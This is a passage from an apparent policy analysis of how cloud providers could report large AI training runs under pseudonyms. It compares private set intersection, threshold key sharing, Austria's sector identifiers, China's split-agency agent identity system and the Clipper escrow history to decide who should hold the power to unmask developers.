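The clouds first have to find the customers they share, and private set intersection lets them do this without revealing the rest of their lists. In a common version, Cloud 1 raises each customer's hashed number to a secret power and sends the results to Cloud 2, which raises them to its own secret power. They then do the same in the other direction. If the customer Alder hashes to 3 and the secret powers are 2 and 4, the result modulo 23 is 6 in either order, so the two clouds' entries for Alder match. Galindo and Verheul's *Pseudonymized Data Sharing* proposes algorithms for intersecting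 research databases whose pseudonyms do not otherwise match.

To add the figures, each cloud splits its number into random shares for three independent servers. In this example, the clouds count in units of 10^25 operations and keep only the last two digits of every sum:

| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud 1 | 61 | 27 | 17 | 05 |
| Cloud 2 | 12 | 80 | 12 | 04 |
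| Cloud 3 | 45 | 09 | 49 | 03 |
| Sum | 18 | 16 | 78 | 12 |

Server A receives only 61, 12 and 45, which give it no information about any cloud's figure. The servers then run another joint calculation to check whether the hidden total is at least 10, and reveal the total to the regulator only if it is. If the clouds received the total as well, Cloud 1 could subtract its own 5 and learn that Alder had used 7 elsewhere.

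This method gives the most privacy of the four, but also the least evidence. Cloud 3 could enter 0 instead of 3, and nobody would see the individual figure. Mishra and colleagues use a technique that checks whether hidden data stays within a size limit, but it would not catch a false 0, which is within any reasonable limit. The regulator would have no chip counts or dates to check the arithmetic against. To find a run split over time, the clouds would have to keep 18 months of figures and enter them again for each calculation. If the servers colluded, they could reconstruct everything the clouds had entered.

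A customer like Alder might also prove its own compute total. In *Privacy-Preserving, Taxable Bank Accounts*, Androulaki, Vo and Bellovin combine unlinkable credentials, digital cash and zero-knowledge proofs so that a tax authority can tax bank accounts without learning which accounts belong to which person. Nobody appears to have worked out a version for compute.

### Austria's sector-specific identifiers

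Austria has run a system of separate but convertible pseudonyms since 2004. Every resident has a registration number, but public bodies in different sectors, such as tax and health, know the same person under different identifiers. Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher (2026), in *bPk#*, give the formula:

identifier = Hash(Encrypt(secret key, registration number), sector)

A central authority has the secret key. When a resident logs in to a public service, the authority computes the resident's identifier for that service's sector and sends it to the service. If the tax office needs to send a resident's file to a municipality, it can attach the municipality's identifier for that person, which it receives encrypted and cannot read. Only the authority can connect identifiers from different sectors or find the person behind one. Private companies have been able to use the system since 2018. The authority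 receives more than 2.5 billion queries a year.

For compute reports, the registrar could take the authority's role, using company numbers and a sector called "large training runs". All three cloud providers would request Alder's identifier and receive the same one. Export-control officials would have a different identifier for Alder, so they could match their files to the regulator's only through the registrar.

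However, the registrar would see every request, so it would know which clouds Alder uses and roughly when. Krenn and colleagues criticize the Austrian system for this, because anyone who gained access to the authority's data could build detailed profiles of millions of people. An outage at the authority also stops everyone who depends on it.

Austria's earlier citizen card avoided the queries by giving people the encrypted number so that they could compute their own identifiers. But people could not prove that they had computed an identifier correctly, and a service could not tell a valid one from random bits. Krenn and colleagues' redesign adds this proof. Creating the pseudonym and proof together takes less than 5 milliseconds, and checking the proof takes less than 10. The redesign involves the authority only when someone needs to link a person's pseudonyms across sectors or identify the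 person. These changes make the Austrian approach similar to the tag.

### Which method suits training reports

| | Who could build a profile | How a provider could cheat | Subsidiaries | Foreign providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag from the credential | Regulator, within one scope | Leave out or understate a job | All use the group's secret | Need the same scope and must accept the credential |
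| Blind service | Regulator, while the pseudonym lasts | As above, or enter the wrong company | Cloud must enter the parent's number | Need access to the service |
| Joint computation | Nobody, unless the servers collude | As above, and nobody sees the false entry | Cloud must enter the parent's number | Must join every calculation |
| Sector identifiers | Regulator; the registrar also sees which clouds ask | As with the blind service | Registrar can assign the group's identifier | Depend on one country's registrar |

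No method forces a provider to report. A cloud that earns $30 million from Alder's smallest portion could leave it out, and the regulator would need to audit invoices and power use to find out. The tag prevents a cloud from attributing Alder's job to an unrelated company, because the cloud would need that company's signature. A customer can defeat all four methods by using a shell company with its own credential.

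If every subsidiary has a copy of Alder's secret and Alder sells one, the buyer can compute Alder's tag and look for it in any leaked data. Alder would then need a new secret, and its total would restart from zero. Alder can avoid this by keeping the secret at the parent company, which would sign the reports for all its subsidiaries.

Foreign clouds are the most serious difficulty. If Alder's third cloud is in a country that has not joined the scheme, the regulator sees only 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Better cryptography cannot recover the missing report. Seferis and Fist consider this a political problem whose solution would require an international body and a standard procedure, although they think providers might exchange information voluntarily before then. A country acting alone could set a warning level of, say, 5 × 10^25 operations and ask more questions of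 any customer above it.

The tag is the easiest method to extend across borders. Countries need to agree on a scope and recognize each other's credentials, but they don't have to trust a foreign converter or jointly keep servers running. Alder could attach two tags, one for its national regulator and one for an international body, and neither organization could match its records to the other's by tag alone.

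In a small national scheme, a registered public key links a customer's reports just as well, unless the registrar should not be able to recognize those reports.

### Whether a shared tag creates a central database

David Chaum's *Security without Identification* warns that common identifiers let organizations combine separate transactions into a dossier on one person. Chaum proposed that people use a different pseudonym with each organization. The tag does the opposite by linking Alder's reports from its three clouds. An opponent of the scheme could fairly say that it gives the regulator a central database of AI developers with the names removed.

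This is largely true. Under tag 12, the regulator can see when and where Alder trains, and on how many chips. Earlier releases of pseudonymous data have shown that removing names offers limited protection. Lehmann cites a study of "anonymized" credit-card records in which researchers could re-identify more than 90 percent of the consumers, and there are far fewer AI developers than cardholders.

But the regulator needs some of this linking to add up a run split across providers, so it can at best limit how much it links and for how long. A scope that covers only large training runs keeps the tag out of tax and procurement files, and a new scope every few years splits the history into separate periods. The regulator could also store little more than a running total for each tag, such as "12: 1.2 × 10^26 since March 2027."

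The low reporting threshold makes such limits more important. At 10^24 operations, it covers jobs that cost about $1 million, and most of the companies that run such jobs will never train a frontier model. If no run lasts longer than 18 months, as Seferis and Fist assume, a small job reported more than 18 months ago cannot be part of a run still in progress. The regulator could delete that report unless the tag's total had come close to 10^26 operations.

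Joint computation would avoid the database, but a regulator asking a judge for a customer's name could then show only a total, with no reports to support it.

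## Splitting the power to unmask between several holders

Once the regulator has linked Alder's three reports, it needs a key-holder to find out who filed them. A single key-holder could also open every other report in private, and if it lost its secret key, y, nobody could unmask a report again.

A government can avoid depending on one body by splitting the key among several holders. Alternatively, it can give two agencies different pieces of information that identify a customer only when combined, as China's identity system for AI agents does.

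### Five shares of one key

Adi Shamir's method of 1979 uses the fact that three points determine a parabola, while many parabolas pass through any two. Suppose any three of five holders should be able to use the key. A trusted dealer draws a parabola whose height at zero is the key, picks the other coefficients at random, and tells each holder the height at that holder's own number. In the small number system used for Alder, the key is 7 and powers repeat after 11 steps, so the heights are remainders on division by 11. If both random coefficients happen to be 1, the parabola is:

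f(z) = 7 + z + z²

Holders 1 to 5 then receive the shares 9, 2, 8, 5 and 4.

Any three of them can rebuild the key by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. The weights depend only on who takes part. With holders 2, 3 and 5, holder 2's weight is 3/(3 − 2) × 5/(5 − 2) = 5. The same rule gives −5 for holder 3, which counts as 6 here, and 1 for holder 5:

5 × 2 + 6 × 8 + 1 × 4 = 62, which leaves 7

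Two shares alone reveal nothing, because each of the 11 possible keys fits them equally well.

The holders should never actually do this sum, since whoever did it could open every report afterward. In threshold decryption, they apply their shares to one report at a time. Alder's first report contains the encrypted pair (R, S) = (8, 16). Each holder j raises R to its share, y_j, and hands over only the result:

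| Holder | Share | Result, 8^share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The weights now become exponents, and 18^5 × 4^6 × 2^1 leaves 12. This is R^y, the number a single key-holder would have computed, and dividing 16 by it gives Alder's handle, 9. Nobody has learned y, and the three results are useless for other reports because each report has its own R.

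A dishonest holder could hand over a wrong number, which would identify the wrong company or none. Each holder's value g^(y_j) therefore goes on the public record at the start. Holder 2's value is 4, so holder 2 has to prove that raising to the same secret power turns 2 into 4 and 8 into 18. In VeilFL, the federated-learning system by Mishra and colleagues, this proof also covers the details of the request, so nobody can pass off a result from one case as another's.

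VeilFL's holders publish their results. If Alder's holders did the same, anyone could compute the handle 9, and the registrar, which knows whose handle that is, would learn that Alder was under investigation. VeilFL avoids this with a second committee that has its own split key, say 4. When Alder registers, it uses the committee's public key to compute 6, and the registrar lists Alder under that number instead of 9. Only the second committee can convert 9 to 6, by raising 9 to the power 4.

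VeilFL can thus link a member's confirmed faults while the member stays anonymous, and the second committee converts the handle only after a set number of faults. But this rule relies on the committee's honesty, because nothing in the mathematics prevents a dishonest quorum from converting the handle at once. A 2006 design by Köpsell, Wendolsky and Federrath keeps the name from the holders as well. According to He and colleagues, only the law-enforcement agency learns the identity.

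### Setting up and replacing the holders

A dealer who hands out shares knows the key, and everyone else has to trust the dealer to forget it. The holders can instead create the key together, as VeilFL's committees do, so that nobody ever knows it. A standard procedure works like this:

1. Each holder draws its own random parabola and privately sends every other holder the height at that holder's number.
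2. It publishes g raised to each of its coefficients, which lets the others check that the heights they received lie on its parabola.
3. Each holder adds up the five heights it now has, including its own. The sum is its share.

The key is the sum of the five parabolas' heights at zero. If these are 3, 10, 6, 1 and 9, they add up to 29, which leaves a remainder of 7. Each holder knows only its own number. Multiplying 2^3, 2^10, 2^6, 2^1 and 2^9 gives the same public key as before, 13.

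The regulator may keep the reports on Alder's 2027 run until 2030, which gives an intruder three years to steal shares one at a time. The holders can prevent this by refreshing their shares. They repeat the procedure with parabolas whose height at zero is 0, and add the new heights to their old shares. The shares 9, 2, 8, 5 and 4 might become 6, 4, 1, 8 and 3. The key is still 7, so it still opens old reports. But an intruder who stole the old shares of holders 2 and 3 and then the new share of holder 5 would compute 6 instead of 7. If the holders delete their old shares, including backups, the intruder has to steal three shares between one refresh and the next to get the key.

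Holders can also pass their role to a new group. Three of them each split their share among the new members, who combine the pieces using the same weights as before. The new group can have a different size and threshold, such as four of seven. However, the key hasn't changed, so three former holders who kept their shares from the same period could still open every report.

Changing the key limits that risk. A government could create a new key whenever customers' pseudonyms change, and have the holders destroy their old shares when the regulator deletes the old reports. In VeilFL, each new committee gets a new policy record, and each member's fault count resets to zero. Mishra and colleagues' security proofs assume that fewer holders than the threshold become corrupt during a key's lifetime, which is harder to rely on the longer the key lasts.

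### The odds with five holders

Suppose each of the five holders independently has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt. This figure is only an illustration. The chance that at least three are corrupt is the sum of the chances for exactly three, four and five:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

That is 0.12 percent, or about one in 860, compared with one in 20 for a single key-holder. The same sum gives the chance that a lawful unmasking fails, if each holder has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable, because three missing holders leave only two. Other arrangements trade one risk against the other:

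| Holders needed | Enough are corrupt to unmask | Too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 0.003% |

Requiring every holder to take part is also fragile in practice. In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to rerun its leadership election because one of three trustees had lost a key and the system needed all three trustees to count the votes.

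Adding more holders adds very little computing time. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, which left out network delays, each stage of opening took less than 2 milliseconds with two of three holders and less than 4.3 milliseconds with five of nine.

All these odds assume that the holders fail independently. If all five keep their shares in the same model of secure hardware, one flaw could expose them all. If one government can compel all five, it can unmask any customer whenever it chooses. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that it would abuse this power. The overall chance of abuse is then:

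0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.051

If unmasking required five of nine holders, the figure would still be just over 5 percent. Adding holders in the same country protects Alder from thieves and rogue employees, but hardly at all from the state. A government that wanted to limit its own power to unmask would have to place some shares abroad, for example two in each of two countries and one in a third, so that no country could compel three holders.

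### Two agencies in China

He and colleagues call the arrangement in China's identity system "split-knowledge binding". The system covers AI agents, programs that act for a person or company online, and its purpose is to let the authorities find out who is behind an agent while the services it deals with never learn the name. For a person, it works like this:

1. The person opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), an institution under China's central planning agency. The app passes the person on to the police ministry's identity service, which checks their identity, including their face.
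2. The ministry's service sends SIC a confirmation and a reference number. SIC always gets the same number for this person, but any other organization would get a different one.
3. The agent creates a key pair, and SIC issues a credential that links the agent's public key to the person's digital identifier at SIC.
4. The agent uses the credential to prove to online services that a verified person is behind it, without showing the name or the reference number. The services keep a record of each proof.

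The ministry therefore never sees the agents, and SIC never sees the name. To trace an agent, a legal authority first compels SIC to hand over the number, then compels the ministry to look up the name behind it. The internet registry CNNIC gives agents their addresses but holds neither record.

For companies, a data service of the market regulator replaces the police ministry. Compute reports could be handled the same way, though nobody appears to have published such a scheme. The registrar would know that reference number 5512 belongs to Alder, and a separate office would know that 5512 reports as K7Q2-94TM-XB31. The regulator would see only the pseudonym.

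A thief who broke into one office would get either names without training runs or pseudonyms without names. But both offices would have the number 5512 in their files, so anyone with both files could use a spreadsheet to match every customer's name to their pseudonym. The separate office could also follow a customer through every change of pseudonym. SIC has the same view of a person's agents, and He and colleagues acknowledge that it could build a profile that is "one compelled disclosure away from a name".

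The separation is institutional, not cryptographic, and one state controls both agencies. The authorities don't have to tell the person that they have been unmasked. The split also depends partly on settings, because SIC's system uses the anonymous mode of the ministry's service, but that service can also return plain names to specially authorized government agencies.

He and colleagues also agree that a threshold key would resist abuse better. They decided against one because it would require rebuilding the national identity service, and because the state would in practice appoint the holders anyway. The second reason is sound for China but would not apply to a scheme with holders in several countries.

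The paper, from July 2026, is not an independent account. Its first author runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. The other authors work for SIC, CNNIC and the company-data service. They disclose all this, and say that outsiders cannot reproduce the system. The paper reports no measurements, though they promise to publish figures on misuse and tracing where government rules allow.

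The ministry's half is already in wide use. The ministry's own cybersecurity bureau (公安部网安局) reports in *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 筑牢数字屏障守护公民个人身份信息安全* (2026) that by July 2026, 40 million people had obtained a digital identity and the service had carried out 280 million checks. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, traces China's path toward state-controlled identity checks online back to 2009 in *Chinas Draft Internet ID Measure Analysis* (2025).

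The complete system was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, but no announcement that it did so appears to exist. Chinese organizations did launch several other identity schemes for agents that year:

- In July, officials presented a national standard and issued more than 2,000 identity codes under it, according to 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).
- In September, a trial network that already ran in Beijing expanded to Xiamen (厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026)).
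- By early October, CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud had introduced a platform based on domain names, certificates and a tamper-resistant log, as IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) describes.

None of these reports mentions a split between the police ministry and SIC. The best candidate for a late launch is an agent registration platform presented in Wuzhen on 4 November, but 科技日报's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026) does not name the platform's operator.

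### Which split protects a customer better

| | Threshold key, 3 of 5 | Two agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Takes three holders; one government can compel those on its territory | Takes both agencies; one state controls both |
| Failure | Works with two holders missing; three lost shares are final | Either agency can block it; ordinary backups prevent data loss |
| Cost | Secure hardware, joint key generation, regular refreshes | Two databases and rules for access |
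| Trace of a request | At least three records, with proofs tied to the request | Up to two separate logs |

The two methods differ most in their protection against mass unmasking. If a state orders both agencies to copy their files once, it can then identify every customer, and the copying might leave only two log entries. A threshold key is just as weak if three holders hand over their shares. But if each holder keeps its share in hardware that never releases it, the holders have to process every report separately, and any one of them could notice a jump from two requests a year to two hundred.

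He and colleagues count the record left at each agency as an advantage over a purely cryptographic split. This is a weak argument, because threshold holders can keep logs as easily as agencies can, and the paper says only that each agency "may" log its step. Nobody can currently reconstruct a trace by combining the two Chinese logs, because that would require both halves of the information. He and colleagues suggest an oversight body with the power to demand and compare both logs.

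Some cryptographic designs make it harder to unmask someone without leaving a record. Mishra and colleagues describe one called PAPR, which hides the committee members' identities from the authority, so the authority has to post a public request to reach them. A committee of five well-known institutions could not be hidden in this way. The institutions could agree to act only on requests in a public log, but three of them could still secretly break that agreement.

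Alder's scheme combines both kinds of split if three of five holders recover the handle and the registrar must supply the name. With the illustrative 5 percent figures, the chance that enough holders and the registrar are all corrupt is about 0.006 percent. The chance that a lawful unmasking fails is about 5 percent, nearly all of it because the registrar may be unavailable. The registrar should therefore keep copies of its list in several places, which adds little risk because the list alone isn't enough to unmask anyone.

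## Who should hold the unmasking key

Splitting the key doesn't settle who should hold the shares, or the whole key if a government decides that one holder is enough. Ordinary escrow offers some guidance. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes an ordinary escrow agent as an independent party that has no stake in the outcome, follows rules everyone involved can see, and is liable for its mistakes. *The Metaphor Is the Key* (Froomkin, 1995) called "escrow" a misnomer for the government scheme of the time, because the scheme mainly served the government and not the owner of the key. Alder is in a similar position to that owner, since it can't choose its key-holder or withdraw. The key-holder therefore has to be independent of both the regulator and the customer.

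### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the authorities listen in during a lawful wiretap. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), AT&T had announced a device that encrypted ordinary telephone calls, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it, partly by agreeing to buy a large number of the devices.

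Each chip had its own secret key. The government split a copy of this key in two and gave the halves to different escrow agents. A wiretap then worked like this:

1. At the start of a call, the chip sent its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key to that call.
2. The agency running the wiretap read the serial number and sent both escrow agents a written request, which also had to state the legal authority for the wiretap. A lawyer on the case had to assure the agents that this authority was valid.
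3. Each agent sent its half of the chip's key, and a special device combined the halves and decrypted the call.

The two escrow agents were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) explains that the government chose them because they could protect sensitive information and respond quickly. But both answered to the president, and the Treasury then included the Secret Service, which ran its own criminal investigations. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, was to monitor compliance with the rules.

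Froomkin pointed out that a presidential decree created the system, so another decree could change the rules for releasing keys at any moment, and in secret. Froomkin's mailing-list message *Re: Your editorial in the 10/14 PCWeek* (1996) proposes a well-drafted statute as the remedy. The government also had doubts about its choice of escrow agents. NIST (1994) told a Senate subcommittee that officials were looking for alternative agents outside the Cabinet departments. It estimated that the escrow facilities would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

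Clipper failed for several reasons. When the government adopted the standard, NIST acknowledged that nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed it. AT&T's device cost more than $1,000, and by early 1996 the company had sold only 10,000 to 15,000, including models without the Clipper chip. Blaze also found a way around the escrow. The chip checked the field containing the escrowed key with a 16-bit checksum, so a user could try about 65,536 random fields until one passed. The call would then go through, but with a field useless to the police.

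Blaze thinks the flaw only hastened Clipper's end. The growing database of keys was an attractive target, and Clipper required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. By the end of the decade, the government had given up on escrow and relaxed the export rules it had used to promote it.

The Clipper case applies only partly to compute. Buying a Clipper telephone was voluntary, but a law could require every cloud provider in a country to report large training runs, although customers who distrusted the key-holder could still move to a foreign cloud. Clipper's choice of escrow agents is more directly relevant. Both agencies were under the same president, so splitting each key between them offered little protection against that president.

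### Warnings and breaches

Blaze was one of 11 computer scientists who examined government access to encryption keys in 1997. In the second edition of their report, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), they argue that every system for such access needs secrets that are highly sensitive and constantly available. Insiders can abuse these secrets, and outsiders can steal them. The added complexity also makes mistakes more likely, and they note that even the NSA's design for Clipper had flaws.

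All 11 returned to the subject, with four new co-authors, after the FBI's director and Britain's prime minister renewed the call for access. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) repeats the warnings about complexity and concentrated targets, and adds that escrow would undo a major improvement in security. Many services now delete the key to each conversation soon after use so that a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages, whereas an escrow agent has to keep the means of reading them.

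Intruders can turn a lawful-access system against its owners. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, someone wiretapped 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, through the access interface of a Vodafone telephone switch. When the NSA tested switches built to comply with wiretap rules, it found security problems in every one submitted.

On 13 November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, announced a larger breach (FBI and CISA, 2024). They said hackers linked to China had broken into several US telecom companies, stolen call records and copied information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the hackers breached at least nine US companies and entered several systems that store wiretap requests.

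The privacy group EPIC (2025) argues that the hack succeeded because US law had required telecom companies to build these systems. The public evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the systems were a target. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reports that a senior FBI official described them as one of several targets. But government custody is not obviously safer. CPO Magazine reports that hackers later entered the FBI's surveillance systems through the infrastructure of a vendor, an internet provider.

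A foreign government that obtains a list of wiretap requests can learn which of its spies the FBI has noticed. Similarly, Alder's rivals or the owner of a shell company could learn from a list of unmasking requests whom the regulator suspects. The key-holder therefore has to protect its correspondence as carefully as the key. Splitting the key among five holders does not protect the requests if all five keep copies of every request on ordinary office computers.

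### From escrowed messages to escrowed names

Abelson and colleagues wrote about the content of private messages, and some of their premises do not hold for the names of companies that train large models.

Speed matters much less here than it did for key recovery in the 1990s, when the Commerce Department's rules gave recovery agents two hours to answer a request, day or night. In 2015, Abelson and colleagues argued that demanding such rapid access would make it impractical to split keys or keep them offline, as security engineers normally would with such valuable secrets. Alder's run takes 90 days, so a key-holder could keep its share in a vault and spend a week on each request. If the run looked dangerous and the regulator had the legal power, it could order the cloud providers to pause the run without knowing whose it was.

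A compute scheme would also be far smaller than the key recovery system Abelson and colleagues had in mind. They expected key recovery to involve more than 17,000 US law enforcement agencies, about 100 million internet users and hundreds of billions of keys. A compute scheme would have one regulator per country and, at a threshold of 10^26 operations, perhaps 20 customers. Abelson and colleagues acknowledge that small key recovery systems are not difficult to build, and they object mainly to large ones.

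Wiretaps have to be secret because suspects who know about them stop talking. But secrecy removes a safeguard, since the owner of a key cannot object to a release they don't know about. Alder cannot undo a training run that three clouds have already reported, so in most cases the key-holder could tell Alder about a request to unmask it. Secrecy would be justified mainly when the regulator suspects that the developer is a shell company that might disappear.

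The complexity argument partly applies here. The encrypted handles, tags and key shares described earlier leave more room for error than a lookup table, and a single weak check could let customers escrow meaningless data, as Clipper's checksum did. The consequences would be milder, because the regulator would lose one way to identify the customer but cloud providers would still have their invoices.

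The invoices also weaken the argument about concentrated targets. A thief who wants Alder's name and schedule can already steal both from Cloud 1. The key is useful only with the regulator's reports and the registrar's list, but a thief with all three could see every large developer's training across every cloud, which no provider can. He and colleagues claim that dividing the information between two agencies answers the argument about concentrated targets, and it does for the stored files. But whoever requests an unmasking has to combine the information, and Abelson and colleagues had already warned that the place where it is combined becomes a new weak point.

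The warning about old data applies fully here. If the regulator keeps reports for three years, a stolen key exposes three years of reports. The warning about precedent also applies, and He and colleagues say their design does not resolve it. Once a government can unmask the customer behind a run of 10^26 operations, it can lower the threshold or let the tax authorities use the same key.

The main problem for an escrow scheme is that the cloud provider already knows its customer's name. Blaze notes that in 2010, US investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. Blaze explains that investigators can usually find the unencrypted text on some computer. Similarly, an investigator could get Alder's name from Cloud 1 with an ordinary subpoena. Escrow would add protection only if the law made the key-holder the sole route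 from a training report to a name.

Whether escrow increases privacy depends on what it is compared with. *Seldom* (2024) proposes an anonymity network that can selectively identify its users, which would give some privacy to people who now browse the internet without any. Pseudonymous reporting would similarly give Alder more privacy than the named reports proposed in 2024. But if US providers currently file no training reports, pseudonymous reporting would reduce Alder's privacy.

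### Eight possible key-holders

A cloud provider doesn't need a key to identify its own customers. Cloud 1 filed the report on K7Q2-94TM-XB31 and knows the customer is Alder, so the regulator could ask Cloud 1, as securities regulators ask brokers. Cloud 1 could answer within hours, but it earns $50 million from Alder's run, so it has a reason to stall or to warn Alder. Giving Cloud 1 the key to every provider's reports would be much worse, because it could use a leaked copy of the reports to identify its rivals' largest customers.

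If the AI regulator held the key, it could use it within minutes, and nobody outside would notice. An official could skip the warrant when the evidence was weak, or find out which runs belonged to a company the minister disliked. Encryption would protect Alder against a thief who stole the reports but not the key, but hardly at all against the regulator.

It is better for a court to decide whether to unmask Alder and for another body to use the key. Judges have little to gain from learning Alder's name, and in a country with independent courts, ministers cannot order them to reveal it. A duty judge can act within hours, although most cases take longer. But courts have less experience protecting cryptographic keys. In August 2025, the US federal judiciary announced stronger protection for sensitive documents after attacks on its case-management system. If one court both approved and carried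 out each unmasking, no one else would check the request. Alder could appeal, but a successful appeal would not make its name secret again.

An independent public body could specialize in this task. If it cost as much as Clipper's escrow facilities, $16 million a year, each of 20 customers would pay $800,000, less than 1 percent of Alder's bill. It should cost less, because it would handle only a few requests a year. Its weakness is that the government would appoint its leaders and set its budget. A statute could give the leaders fixed terms and forbid them to open a report without a court order. He et al. recommend three more safeguards against the gradual expansion of such powers: an oversight body that can enforce the rules, regular reviews with expiry dates, and published statistics on how often the authorities trace someone.

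A private escrow agent comes closest to the ordinary meaning of escrow. It can sign a contract with service standards, carry insurance and pay damages. But an employee could sell the names, and a foreign company or one of Alder's rivals could buy the agent. Courts in any country where it has offices, including its own, can compel it to disclose the names. The damage from a leak could exceed what the agent and its insurer can pay.

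An industry association has the most obvious conflict of interest. Its members compete with Alder and would like to know when Alder's next model is due. They might also delay unmasking requests about one another. Associations often have small staffs, so they would probably hire a contractor to protect the key.

Alder's government would find it harder to compel a foreign public body, but that body's own government may want the same information. An international body could be neutral, and such bodies usually have legal immunity, so national courts cannot force them to open a report. That immunity also makes it hard for Alder to sue over a mistake. No international body currently holds keys of this kind, and creating one would probably take years.

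A committee can combine several of these holders through threshold decryption. For example, a law could give one share each to a court office, an independent public body and a private agent in the United States, and one each to public bodies in two other countries. If any three shares were enough, the US government could get them by compelling the three domestic holders. If four were required, it would have to persuade at least one foreign holder, and the foreign holders could block a request only if both refused. At the failure rates used earlier, about 2.3 percent of lawful requests would then fail.

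The committee's main weakness is that each member can blame the others for a mistake. The law could address this by requiring every member to sign the committee's decision, and by requiring the authority that requested the unmasking to pay compensation.

| Key-holder | Gain from misuse | Who can compel it | Ability to guard the key | Speed | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Low for its own customers, high for rivals' | Any state where it operates | Good | Hours | The provider, under its contract |
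| AI regulator | High | Its own government | Mixed | Minutes | A minister, if anyone notices |
| Court | Low | Higher courts, under the law | Mixed | Hours to weeks | A higher court, on appeal |
| Independent public body | Low | Courts; government through budget and appointments | Good if well funded | About a day | The body, before parliament and the courts |
| Private agent | Medium | Courts where it operates | Good | Hours | The agent and its insurer |
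| Industry association | High | Courts where it operates | Weak without a contractor | Days | The association, with limited funds |
| Foreign or international body | Varies with its members' interests | Its host state, or nobody if immune | Untested for this task | Weeks or months | Its member states, in practice |
| Mixed committee | Low for each member | No single state, if the shares are well placed | Best, if members use different systems | Days to weeks | Unclear unless the law names someone |

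These ratings are judgments, since nobody has used any of these arrangements for compute reports. For a national scheme with mostly domestic customers, the best single holder is probably an independent public body that acts only on a court order. A committee is worth the extra work when customers have reason to fear the government that set up the scheme.

### The test by He and colleagues

He and colleagues propose a test for whether a state should hold identities in escrow at all. It first asks whether a person or company has more to fear from private firms or from the state. If private firms are the greater danger, escrow with the state is the default, because it keeps the name away from those firms. If the state is, people should keep their own credentials and decide what to reveal.

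The result can also depend on how serious the legal consequences of the activity are, since victims need someone to hold responsible, and on whether courts really constrain whoever can trace an identity. Where courts do not, escrow should not be used, even if private firms are the greater danger.

The test makes people state what they disagree about but leaves the hardest judgments to them. He and colleagues decline to judge whether Chinese courts constrain the state in their own system. The main question also offers only two answers, escrow with the state or credentials that people control themselves, and He and colleagues don't explain when the test would select a threshold key.

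They designed their system to hide a name from businesses, whereas the pseudonym hides Alder's name from the regulator. They also note that organizations' identities are largely public. In Alder's case, the secret is which training runs belong to it.

Alder's reports could reveal its plans to rivals, and a hostile official could use them to single it out for investigation. But if Alder controlled its own credentials, it could decline to identify itself, which would make the scheme useless against a developer with something to hide. Large training runs already carry legal duties, so the regulator has reason to want a reliable way to identify the developer. Alder can also go to a US court if the key-holder breaks the law. Escrow is therefore defensible for Alder, as long as a statute requires a court order for unmasking and the regulator does not hold the key.

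The result may be different for a German developer that rents from Alder's first cloud, in Iowa. The developer has no vote in the United States, and US constitutional limits on searches protect foreigners abroad less than they protect Americans. Abelson and colleagues warned that national agencies might abuse escrowed keys to help their own country's companies. If the developer competes with American ones, it has good reason to see the US government as the greater danger. A US key-holder would pass the test only if US law gave foreign customers the same court protection it gives Alder, and even then the developer might prefer a key-holder at home.

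When a senator asked why foreigners would buy a product with an American back door, NIST similarly answered that demand would depend on whom buyers saw as a threat. A foreign pay-television company, for example, might worry about viewers who didn't pay rather than about US intelligence. By this reasoning, a foreign hospital that trains a medical model might accept a US key-holder, but one of Alder's direct competitors or a contractor for a defense ministry probably would not.

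### When the parties are in different countries

Suppose the German developer rents machines in Norway from an American cloud provider. Germany has authority over the developer, the United States over the provider and Norway over the data center. All three may want the training report, and each has some way to demand the developer's name. The central question, which Abelson and colleagues raised in 2015, is whether one of two governments sharing an escrow system can get access alone or needs the other's agreement.

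If either government can open a report, the developer has only the protection of the weaker legal system. If both must agree, either can protect a favored company by refusing. The United States would probably not let China veto the unmasking of a customer suspected of evading US export controls.

Another option is to give the key to a body in the customer's home country, so that the US regulator would have to ask a German body for the name of a German customer. But the regulator needs to know which country to ask, and this would identify the customer if only one German company could afford such a run. A single key-holder for the whole European Union would hide the customer among more companies.

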